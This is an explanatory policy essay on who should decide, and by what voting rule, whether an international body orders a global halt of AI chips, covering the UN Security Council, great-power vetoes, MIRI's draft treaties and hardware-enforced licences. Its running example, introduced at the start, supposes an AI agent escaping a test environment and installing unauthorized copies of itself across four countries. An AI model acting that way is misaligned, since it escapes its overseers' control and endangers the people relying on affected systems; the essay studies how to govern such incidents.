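# Decision rules for an international body authorizing a global AI chip halt

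## What a global AI chip halt is and what its decision rule must settle

A global AI chip halt is an order that stops AI chips, or a defined class of work on them, in many countries at once. AI chips are processors specialized for training or running AI models, and they usually sit by the thousand in data centers. Several proposals would let an international body issue such an order in an emergency. Each needs a decision rule that sets who may propose a halt, who decides, how much agreement it takes, and what happens if nobody decides.

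Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, escapes a company's test environment and installs unauthorized copies of itself on rented chips in four countries. The company hands over its logs and asks the four governments to shut down the data centers involved. Two governments find the logs convincing, but the other two doubt them because they come from a foreign company and can't be checked quickly. Those two are also reluctant to shut down data centers that run their banks' payment systems. If only the first two governments act, the agent keeps running in the other two countries.

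The first step of this invented case is plausible. Models have escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement in which the California governor's office was arguing for new powers.

### How a halt reaches a chip

The host state is the state where the chips are located. Its law governs the data center, and the company operating the data center controls the power and the network cables. To shut off the chips, an international body therefore has to act through the host state, the company or both, or through a mechanism in the chips themselves.

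Under a stop order, the international body decides, the host state passes the order on, and the operator cuts the power or the connection. The last step is easy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, says in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, Scientific American, September 2026) that a local cutoff amounts to unplugging a cable. The order can fail at the earlier steps, because a host state that doubts the evidence can delay passing the order on while the chips keep running.

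A lapsing permission reverses this. It is a license that chips need to run and that expires unless someone renews it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described a plain version to Hall: "Every minute, some message must come in." If the authorities' message does not arrive, the chip does not operate. No council could vote 1,440 times a day, so a machine would presumably send the messages and the members would decide when it should stop. Nitzberg was describing something engineers could build, but he also said that an AI kill switch remains "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

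The two designs matter for the decision rule because they differ in what happens when the council deadlocks. The chips keep running under a stop order but shut down under a permission that lapses unless renewed, so a member who can veto renewal can force a halt.

A halt can also be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November 2026 survey from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, divides the options by level, from physical infrastructure through networks to software. Each level has an "intervention owner" who has technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The scope of the action can vary at every level. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a network provider can block one address or cut the links between many. Broader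 actions disrupt more unrelated activity.

The right mechanism depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader measures at once and more coordination. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever issues the order needs to know where the incident originates, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

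In the four-country case, if investigators knew which machines held the copies, four narrow orders would be enough, and even the doubting governments might agree to disconnect a few racks. Because investigators don't know where the copies are, the proposal widens to whole data centers, and then to every large cluster in the country. The broadest halts will therefore tend to come up for decision when there is the least evidence, which is also when a host state has the best reasons to refuse.

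### Why the order might have to cross borders

The fullest argument for an international halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers think the present course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. A "Halt" would use it to impose a worldwide moratorium on the most capable ("frontier") AI systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. They think that could take decades.

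Barnett and Scher argue for an international approach partly by comparing it with the alternatives. Without an agreement, a government that wants to stop an AI project in another country can try to dominate AI development worldwide or threaten to sabotage the project. They rate the risk of war as high in both cases and low under an Off Switch and Halt, which they also consider internationally legitimate. These ratings are their own judgments, and they concede that their preferred option is difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI.

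Incentives are a further reason. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives work against using it, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and weakens the operator's competitive position. He was speaking of AI systems in general, but the point carries over to governments. A host state that halts alone bears the whole cost of its idle chips and gains little safety if the same work continues across the border. An order that binds everyone at once would spread that cost and require the work to stop on both sides of the border.

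But Vermeer also said that carrying out such measures on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do," and that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. If he is right, the case for a global halt has to rest on something worse than has yet happened, such as an agent spread over many countries or a training run that several governments judge too dangerous to let anyone finish.

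Barnett and Scher leave open how international a Halt needs to be and on what time scale. Their research agenda covers graded levels, from acute risk mitigation to a short-term pause and then a long-term moratorium. These levels matter for the decision rule because a government might let a vote shut down its data centers for two days but never let the same kind of vote shut them down for ten years. Barnett and Scher also write that the ability to stop should be uncontroversial even among people who disagree about whether to use it. This seems doubtful, because states cannot build a shared ability to stop without first agreeing on who may use it, and a state that expects to be outvoted has reason to oppose building it.

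### What a decision rule has to settle

Voting is only one part of the rule. The table sets out the parts and applies each to the invented case.

| Part of the rule | What the drafters must decide | In the four-country case |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Who may put a halt to the decision-makers | The company, one of the convinced governments, or a technical inspectorate |
| Voters | Which states vote, and whether their votes count equally | The four host states, or a wider membership that includes countries with few AI chips |
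| Threshold | How many votes adopt a halt | Three of four, or fourteen of twenty |
| Veto | Whether a single member can block what the others support | Either doubting government, if host states hold a veto |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides in time | The chips keep running, or they stop |
| Scope | Which chips, or which kinds of work | The data centers named in the logs, or every large cluster in the four countries |
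| Duration | How long a halt lasts without a further decision | Seventy-two hours, or until the members vote to end it |
| Review and restart | Who examines the evidence afterwards, and who may turn the chips back on | Inspectors whom the doubting governments trust, a court, or the same council |

Small changes in these settings reverse the outcome. If the four host states vote equally and a simple majority decides, a halt needs three votes. The two doubters are then a blocking minority, the smallest group that can prevent a decision, and the chips stay on. If twenty states vote and the threshold is two-thirds, a halt needs fourteen votes and seven can block it. The two doubters then lose unless they find five allies, even though the chips are on their soil. If each host state also had a veto, any one of them could block the halt alone.

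Membership is contentious for the same reason. In remarks published in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He also said that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. A council of everyone an AI disaster could harm would have very different members from one made up of the hardware's owners.

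The restart rule can matter as much as the vote that begins a halt. If the council of twenty also needs fourteen votes to end a halt, seven states can keep the chips switched off for as long as they like. If the halt instead expires after seventy-two hours unless fourteen members extend it, seven states can end it. A host state deciding whether to join would want to know which rule it was accepting, because only the second caps its loss.

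Any decision rule will sometimes lead to a missed halt or a mistaken halt. A missed halt is a failure to stop the chips when the facts justified stopping them. In the example, this happens if the two doubters block the order and the agent turns out to be as dangerous as the company feared. A mistaken halt is one that the facts did not justify. This happens if the members shut down the data centers, payments fail, and investigators find that the logs recorded a harmless test. Both terms refer to the facts as they later emerge, so members can vote reasonably on the evidence they have and still order a mistaken halt. A halt can also be partly missed or partly mistaken. An order that arrives after the agent has moved elsewhere is largely a missed halt, and an order that stops a whole country's chips to reach one rack is a mistaken halt for all the other chips.

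### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body appears to have a power designed for halting AI chips globally. The UN Security Council can bind states when it finds a threat to international peace, but it has never used that authority to stop AI chips. Among the UN's dedicated AI bodies, the Global Dialogue is a forum for discussing how to set rules. GDN Online reported when the Dialogue opened that its organizers did not intend it to produce a treaty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all governments the same evidence. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres described both to the Security Council on November 24 as tools for building cooperation, and spoke of a multilateral framework as something to work toward.

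The day before, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres had urged member states to develop that framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's list of the framework's contents includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but no emergency power to stop chips. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

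National governments have gone further, though mostly on paper. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to its sponsor, Congressman Ted Lieu (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario," which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

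California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that same month. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The report that followed in November recommended giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

These measures target companies. An order to an American developer has little effect on a copy running abroad on chips that the developer does not control. Asked in Bridgetown whether her government should be able to cut off access to a foreign laboratory's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes, and added that this had to be a condition of the sale. Lawmakers have not settled the decision rule even within one country. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill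 AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

There are five main positions on who should decide on an international halt. Some people would give the most powerful states a veto because they believe no halt can work if those states oppose it. Others favor majority voting, or weighted voting in which a member's votes depend on its population, budget share or computing capacity. Supporters of automatic triggers would have states agree in advance on conditions that start a halt without a new vote. A fourth group would let an executive order a halt and answer for it afterwards. The fifth position, which governments wary of outside control would prefer, leaves the order to each host state. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether a state can consent by treaty, before any emergency,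 to orders it may later oppose, and about how many mistaken halts are worth risking to avoid missing a necessary one.

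## The case for a great-power veto

Supporters of a veto want a great power's refusal to come out in the council, before the council orders a halt. If a small country refuses to halt its chips, the other members can cut off its trade and its supply of new chips until it gives in. They can do far less to the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe them as the centers of most frontier AI development. If either government rejected a halt, its data centers would keep running while every state that obeyed lost money and fell behind. The members who had voted for the halt would then have to drop the matter or escalate, first with sanctions and later perhaps with sabotage or air strikes.

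The founders of the United Nations reasoned the same way. At the San Francisco conference in June 1945, the governments sponsoring the draft Charter told the smaller states that nobody could expect the permanent members to act on a decision they had not agreed to when the matter was as serious as peace and security. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates to show them that rejecting the veto would destroy the Charter, and the smaller states gave way.

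A veto also makes joining less risky. A government can let inspectors into its data centers, help pay for the off-switches and share information about an incident, knowing that no order can bind it without its agreement. The states whose cooperation matters most then need not oppose the off-switch for fear of being outvoted.

### The route through the Security Council

The UN Security Council already works on this principle and could order a halt without a new treaty. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. In the four-country case, where an escaped AI agent is running copies of itself on rented chips, the steps would be these:

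1. A member asks for a meeting. Under Article 28 of the Charter, every Council member keeps a representative at UN headquarters so that the Council can meet at any time. Putting the incident on the agenda counts as procedure, which takes nine votes and which nobody can veto.
2. The Council determines under Article 39 that the agent is a threat to the peace. The Charter leaves that phrase undefined, and members have applied it to much more than armies crossing borders. In April 2004 they applied it to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in September 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. An agent breaking into foreign networks would probably qualify. A training run that some governments merely think reckless is a harder case.
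3. The Council picks a measure under Article 41, which covers steps short of armed force. The examples there include the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", so disconnecting a data center from the network fits the text almost as it stands. Switching off the chips is not among the examples. But the article introduces them with the words "may include", and appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 1995 that the list is only illustrative.
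4. The members vote under Article 27(3). A halt needs nine of the fifteen votes, and it fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block the decision, a practice that the International Court of Justice upheld in 1971.
5. The order takes effect. Under Article 24, the UN's members have agreed that the Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace, and under Article 25 that they will accept and carry out its decisions. That duty falls on all 193 members, including the host states that had no vote. Nor can a host state object that its data centers are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement measures of this kind.

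A permanent member may vote on its own case when the Council is considering a binding halt. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is dealing with the peaceful settlement of disputes, and a binding halt is an enforcement measure. If one of the two doubting governments in the example were Russia's, it could veto an order against its own data centers. A doubting government without a permanent seat would need a permanent member willing to veto the order, or seven members willing to withhold their votes.

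Permanent members can also veto the lifting of a halt, because a halt without an expiry date ends only when the Council passes another resolution. Most of the trade ban that the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 stayed in force until May 2003, after the government it targeted had fallen. Drafters can avoid this by setting a time limit, or by requiring a new resolution to continue the halt if a member challenges it, so that a veto would end the halt. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under a similar rule, which restored them unless the Council passed a resolution to continue sanctions relief.

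The Council's main weakness for this purpose is its membership. The winners of the Second World War gave themselves the permanent seats, and some of today's AI chips are in countries without one. Britain, France and Russia could each block a halt that the United States and China both wanted. The enforcement argument partly supports their vetoes, since all three have nuclear weapons, but it is much stronger for the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from.

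### What the Council has done in emergencies

The Council can act quickly. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the same day the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, by fourteen votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. Four days later it banned nearly all trade with Iraq. The facts were clear, and no permanent member was willing to protect the invader. But Iraq kept its army in Kuwait until a US-led coalition drove it out in February 1991. A determined host state might defy a halt order in the same way, which would leave plenty of time for its chips to finish their computations.

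The Security Council can act when the veto powers agree, as it did on Syria's chemical weapons. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, for which government forces and their opponents blamed each other, the United States and Russia negotiated a plan to remove Syria's chemical arsenal. The Council made the plan binding by a unanimous vote on September 27, and by the following June inspectors had removed the last of the declared stockpile from the country. In August 2015 the Council set up a team of investigators to identify who was behind further attacks.

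Then the agreement between the powers broke down. On February 28, 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the use of chemical weapons in Syria. On April 12, Russia vetoed a condemnation of the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. On October 24, it vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, two days before they reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack. It blocked two more attempts to extend the mandate on November 16 and 17, and a proposal for a new investigation on April 10, 2018. The last two drafts each received twelve of fifteen votes.

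Supporters of the veto can fairly point out that the one measure that removed weapons was the one Washington and Moscow had agreed on beforehand. But the later vetoes stopped more than an unenforceable order. They also ended an inquiry that was producing evidence, and letting the investigators finish would not have caused a great-power war. In an AI emergency, the evidence would be incomplete and held mostly by one company or government. A permanent member that could veto an inquiry could stop the others from learning whether a halt was needed.

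### A council of two

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would give a veto to the leading AI powers. Its Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, which would decide by consensus, so either could block a proposal. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the technical limits. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The two members would jointly appoint the body's Director-General, who could change certain limits alone for thirty days in an emergency.

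The draft is mainly about training, and it measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side's inspectors could withhold it. If monitoring of an approved run revealed worrying capabilities or behavior, the technical body could order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe.

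Under these clauses, either Washington or Beijing can keep a training run from starting by refusing to approve it. Once a run is under way, the technical body can pause it, but either government can cancel the pause with a veto. Each government could therefore prevent new training in the other's data centers, and could also protect a run of its own that the inspectors had come to fear. The power to block new runs is a much stronger safeguard than anything the Security Council has, but the power to cancel a pause leaves the usual problem of the veto in place during the hours when a halt would matter most.

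The draft also would not stop the escaped agent in the four-country case. It leaves existing models running, and Scher and colleagues say that controls on running models would need more invasive measures than controls on training them. The two governments could add such a power later, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that any fundamental change requires an amendment adopted by consensus in the Executive Council.

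Scher and colleagues would limit the veto to the United States and China partly because an agreement is quicker to change when fewer parties have to approve the change. They also argue that neither country can make a halt work alone. They estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. The two countries therefore also need the rest of the world to follow. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, through security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and through sanctions if those fail.

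Those other states would accept binding limits on their chips without having a vote. The two members could invite some of them to join deliberations and see sensitive information. They could also admit others to the Executive Council, but each new member would add another veto. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not be a party. Scher and colleagues hope that it would declare itself bound, as it has with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A great-power veto protects a host state such as Japan or Brazil only when one of the two great powers shares its objections.

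### A veto written into the chips

Both designs depend on governments carrying out orders. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, June 2025), funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes a mechanism called "flexHEG" that would have the chips do part of that work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. This guarantee processor could enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of models beyond a certain size. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. It would also need a regular software update, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if none arrived. Each update is therefore a lapsing permission to use the chip, and whoever signs the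 updates controls the chip.

The power to sign rule changes could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend a small set of "approvers", each a major state or group of states. The manufacturer would build the approvers' public keys into the device, which would accept a rule change only if every approver had signed it. Each approver would have a veto over any new rule, including one that stopped the chips. Smaller states could share one approver's seat as a bloc.

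As an alternative to an approver system, Aarne and Petrie considered a voting system in which an update would need k of n votes and states could hold different numbers of votes. They doubt that major states would accept it unless each held enough votes to block an update. Other states might throttle a type of chip mainly used by a state without a blocking share, or pressure that state into sharing its technology. No formula guarantees that future rules will be neutral, so each major state would bargain for a blocking share, and the voting system would in effect become an approver system.

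They also give a counterargument, which is that some people may want a supermajority to be able to restrain a single state, especially if they fear that one country will use AI to gain overwhelming power. States might agree to that if they did not know which of them would be restrained. The leading powers in 1945 or 2025 had a fair idea of who they were, so the prediction that they would insist on blocking power is probably right. But a prediction about bargaining does not show that the result would be good for anyone else.

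Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approver has a veto, the system can be no more cautious than its most risk-tolerant approver, because that state can refuse any new restriction. Adding approvers makes this problem worse and slows every change.

A veto over updates creates a second danger. If the approvers disagreed about the next update, the current one would expire and all the chips would lock. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the existing rules. The effect on a halt depends heavily on how many approvers there are:

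| Approvers | Signatures needed for a new rule that stops chips | Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Refusals that would lock the chips at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States and China were the only approvers, a majority would require both. Either could therefore block an immediate halt, or cause one within three months by declining to sign an extension. With five approvers, a single state could still block a new halt rule but would need two partners to let the current rules expire. Neither arrangement would help much with an escaped agent, which might require a response within hours, unless the approvers had already shortened the updates' lifetime.

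Another of their designs fits an emergency better. Each chip would need an unexpired operating license, but a signature from any one of several major states would keep it valid. The chip would stop only if all of those states withheld their signatures, so each of them could veto a halt. Aarne and Petrie also mention the opposite arrangement, in which any single approver could stop everything, and suggest that it might be tolerable for chips used in AI research if the chips that run everyday services stayed on.

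### Why unanimity can be the best rule available

Economists worked out a general version of the argument from enforcement two decades before anyone proposed applying it to AI chips. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli (2006) asked why so many international bodies decide by unanimity. Under ordinary voting theory, which assumes that losers obey, majority rule usually leaves everyone better off over time than a rule that lets one objector stop everything, as long as members know they will win some votes and lose others. Maggi and Morelli instead modeled sovereign members who vote on a series of joint actions, with nobody outside the organization able to make a losing member comply.

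A simplified version of the losing member's choice shows what follows. Call the cost of obeying this year's decision L, and let V be the yearly value to the member of an organization that keeps working. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much weight it gives to next year compared with this year. If disobeying would end cooperation for good, the member complies only when

L ≤ δV / (1 − δ).

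Suppose V is 1 and δ is 0.9. The future is then worth 9, so the member would obey an order that meant a loss of 5 but ignore one that meant a loss of 10. If δ rises to 0.95, the future is worth 19 and the member would obey both. Majority rule can therefore work without outside enforcement if members care enough about the future. If they don't, the losers ignore the majority's decisions, and unanimity does better because the organization acts only when every member gains. Maggi and Morelli found unanimity to be the best rule under a wide range of conditions.

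Their result supports a great-power veto only with an adjustment, because unanimity gives every member a veto, including the smallest. The adjustment is to require unanimity only among the states that nobody can coerce, with some lower threshold for the rest. This is reasonable because the argument depends on the lack of an enforcer, and powerful states can enforce decisions against weak ones.

L grows with the length of the halt, so even a great power might obey a vote for a two-day halt but not for a ten-year one. A government that thinks it is months away from a decisive lead in AI may put almost no value on cooperation afterwards, because it expects to be in charge by then. The right-hand side of the inequality would then be close to zero, and the government would obey hardly any halt it had not consented to.

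The model's central assumption seems to fail if chips enforce the rules themselves. An outvoted state cannot ignore the vote if flexHEG devices block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie listed this among the main advantages of chip-enforced rules, since no participant could rewrite the rules alone and so none could abandon them suddenly. A state able to make its own chips could leave by producing unlocked ones, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react. They added that no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

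But hardware enforcement mostly moves the problem to the decision to join. A state that cannot disobey later has more to lose by signing now, and nobody can force a great power to install the locks. It would ask for its veto before agreeing to them. Hardware enforcement therefore weakens Maggi and Morelli's argument as it applies to obeying a vote, but not as it applies to joining.

The locks might also fail. Petrie and colleagues think some version of the technology is feasible but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly learns to break the locks on its own chips and then uses its veto to keep everyone else's chips locked. They think this possibility alone could make chip-enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They conclude that an agreement between two rival blocs would probably be more stable if it relied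 on inspection alone, because each side could respond at once if it caught the other cheating.

Aarne and Petrie also estimated what would keep two rivals in an agreement when neither can force the other to stay. Suppose that the first to break it has a 75% chance of winning the race, and that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 1.125 times the balance (0.75 × 1.5). A catastrophe risk of about 11% cancels that advantage, which matches their own figure of roughly 10%. The model is crude, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that great powers could keep to a halt without locks if the leaders of both believed the danger was real. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to use a veto, and outvoting leaders who didn't would achieve little.

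### The Baruch Plan and the protection of violators

The best-known objection to a great-power veto came on June 14, 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium. Once its controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. Baruch attached a condition about punishment: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." With a veto, he argued, a permanent member of the Security Council could sign the treaty, build bombs in secret and then block every penalty.

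The objection applies to AI chips with little change. The states that would hold a veto over a halt have the most chips and the strongest laboratories, so they are also the most likely to have a dangerous system on their soil. A veto would let them block a halt in the very situation the other states built the off-switch for. It can only add to the number of missed halts, and how many it adds depends on how often the great powers disagree.

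Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on June 19 by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their existing bombs within three months. He rejected any change to the rule that the permanent members must be unanimous. The Soviet position made sense because most of the commission's twelve members were friendly to Washington. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have been subject to inspection and punishment by a majority that the United States could usually count on, while the United States kept its own bombs until the last stage of the plan.

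Some Americans also thought Baruch had made a mistake. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, had overseen the report behind Baruch's plan, and that report contained nothing about the veto. Acheson believed that threats of swift punishment added nothing to the treaty and would lose any chance of Soviet agreement. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. The report relied on warning instead. If a country seized the authority's plants, the others would be alerted and have time to respond.

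On December 30, 1946, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Supporters of a veto can cite the Baruch Plan as a proposal that won a majority vote but never became a treaty. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima and might well have refused inspection under any voting rule. The dispute does show that a state expecting to be in the minority will treat the removal of its veto as a threat, even when the stated target is only rule-breakers.

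MIRI's draft is closer to Acheson's answer. According to its summary, the Executive Council would rule on alleged violations. The Council acts by consensus, so it appears that the United States or China could block a finding against itself. But any party with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the Council's agreement. These range from trade restrictions to cyber attacks and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes, which the Council would review. A rival could therefore strike the accused power even after it vetoed the finding. That closes part of Baruch's loophole but brings back the risk of war that the veto was supposed to reduce.

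A narrower veto would answer more of the objection. The great powers could keep the right to block a halt but give up the right to block inspections, meetings or the publication of evidence. Under that rule Russia could have vetoed sanctions on Syria in 2017 but not the renewal of the investigators' mandate. A power that blocked a halt would at least have to do so after the evidence was public, and other host states could use it to decide whether to shut down their own chips.

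### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US-China talks of autumn 2026 give some indication of what the two leading AI powers would consent to, which matters for any design that rests on their consent. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel in nearly identical words but kept the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

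A warning channel is useful because neither government is likely to approve a halt on evidence it is seeing for the first time. But the channel has no power to order anything. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

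The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). One outlet, BigGo Finance, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The most specific result concerned the military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points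 out.

None of these reported agreements would let either country stop chips in the other or commit the two to a joint halt. MIRI sketches a path toward its treaty in which the second stage includes secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations over verifiable limits on training come after that. The September channel would be part of the second stage if the two governments staff and use it. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

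## The case for majority and weighted voting

The agreements that Trump and Xi reached this autumn concern two governments, but an escaped AI agent or an AI-designed virus could do its damage in countries that have no AI data centers. Supporters of majority voting think those countries should have a say in a halt, and that no government should be able to shield a dangerous project just because the project is on its soil.

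A rough calculation shows why supporters of majority and weighted voting distrust the host state's own judgment. Suppose a training run is worth $100 billion to its host and carries an expected loss of $1 trillion, spread evenly over the world's people. A host with 4% of the world's population, about the American share, bears $40 billion of that loss. It still expects a net gain of $60 billion, while the rest of the world bears the other $960 billion of the loss. The host could protect the run with a veto, but a vote among all the states at risk would probably stop it.

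Majority rule does badly when the risk is smaller. If the expected loss is only $50 billion, the run is a net benefit to the world. But the other states bear $48 billion of the loss and get none of the profit, so they would still vote to stop it. A council made up mostly of states without AI chips will tend to order too many halts unless the hosts share the gains.

A few countries host most AI computing power. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world.

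Majority voting has already got around one veto of the kind its supporters oppose. After Russia used its veto to end the Security Council's investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, Britain took the question to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify those responsible for attacks. In April 2020 its investigators reported that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in 2017, and a year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Neither vote forced Syria to give up any weapons, but a chip council that could order investigations by majority vote would at least obtain evidence that a host wanted to keep quiet.

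### Fifteen seats and no veto

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban large training runs and set up an International Superintelligence Agency to police the ban. Five of the fifteen seats on the agency's Executive Council would go to the Security Council's permanent members. A conference of all the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions.

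Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If all fifteen vote, eight can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must give access within 24 hours. Eight can also find that a state has broken the treaty, and can then call for sanctions or require it to give up AI hardware. Ten votes, or two-thirds, are needed to appoint or recall the agency's Director-General. Exempting an activity such as medical AI from the training limits also takes ten, so an exemption requires more votes than a penalty.

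Under MIRI's draft of November 2025, the Director-General can change the limits alone for thirty days in an emergency. After that, the change needs the Council's approval. The members first try to reach consensus. If they have not done so after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The 24-hour rule appears only in this clause, though it would suit a halt just as well.

The draft gives the agency two powers that amount to a halt. The agency can pause training runs that look dangerous, as in the later draft, and it can require operators to power off AI hardware when it can't verify what the hardware is doing. The draft does not specify a vote for either order. If the Council made the decision, its general rule of a simple majority would apply.

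The quorum is two-thirds, or ten of the Council's fifteen members. If only ten attend, six votes are a majority, so 40% of the Council could stop chips in every member state. Six members could also block a vote by staying away, which would leave the Council one short of a quorum. Defeating a proposal at a full meeting takes eight "no" votes, so a minority of six has more power if it boycotts the meeting than if it attends. Drafters could prevent such boycotts from blocking a vote by counting absent members toward the quorum once they have had proper notice.

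In the four-country case, the two doubting governments would hold at most two of the fifteen votes, and neither could protect its data centers on its own. But this draft, like the later one, limits training, so it would need an extra clause to stop an agent that is already running.

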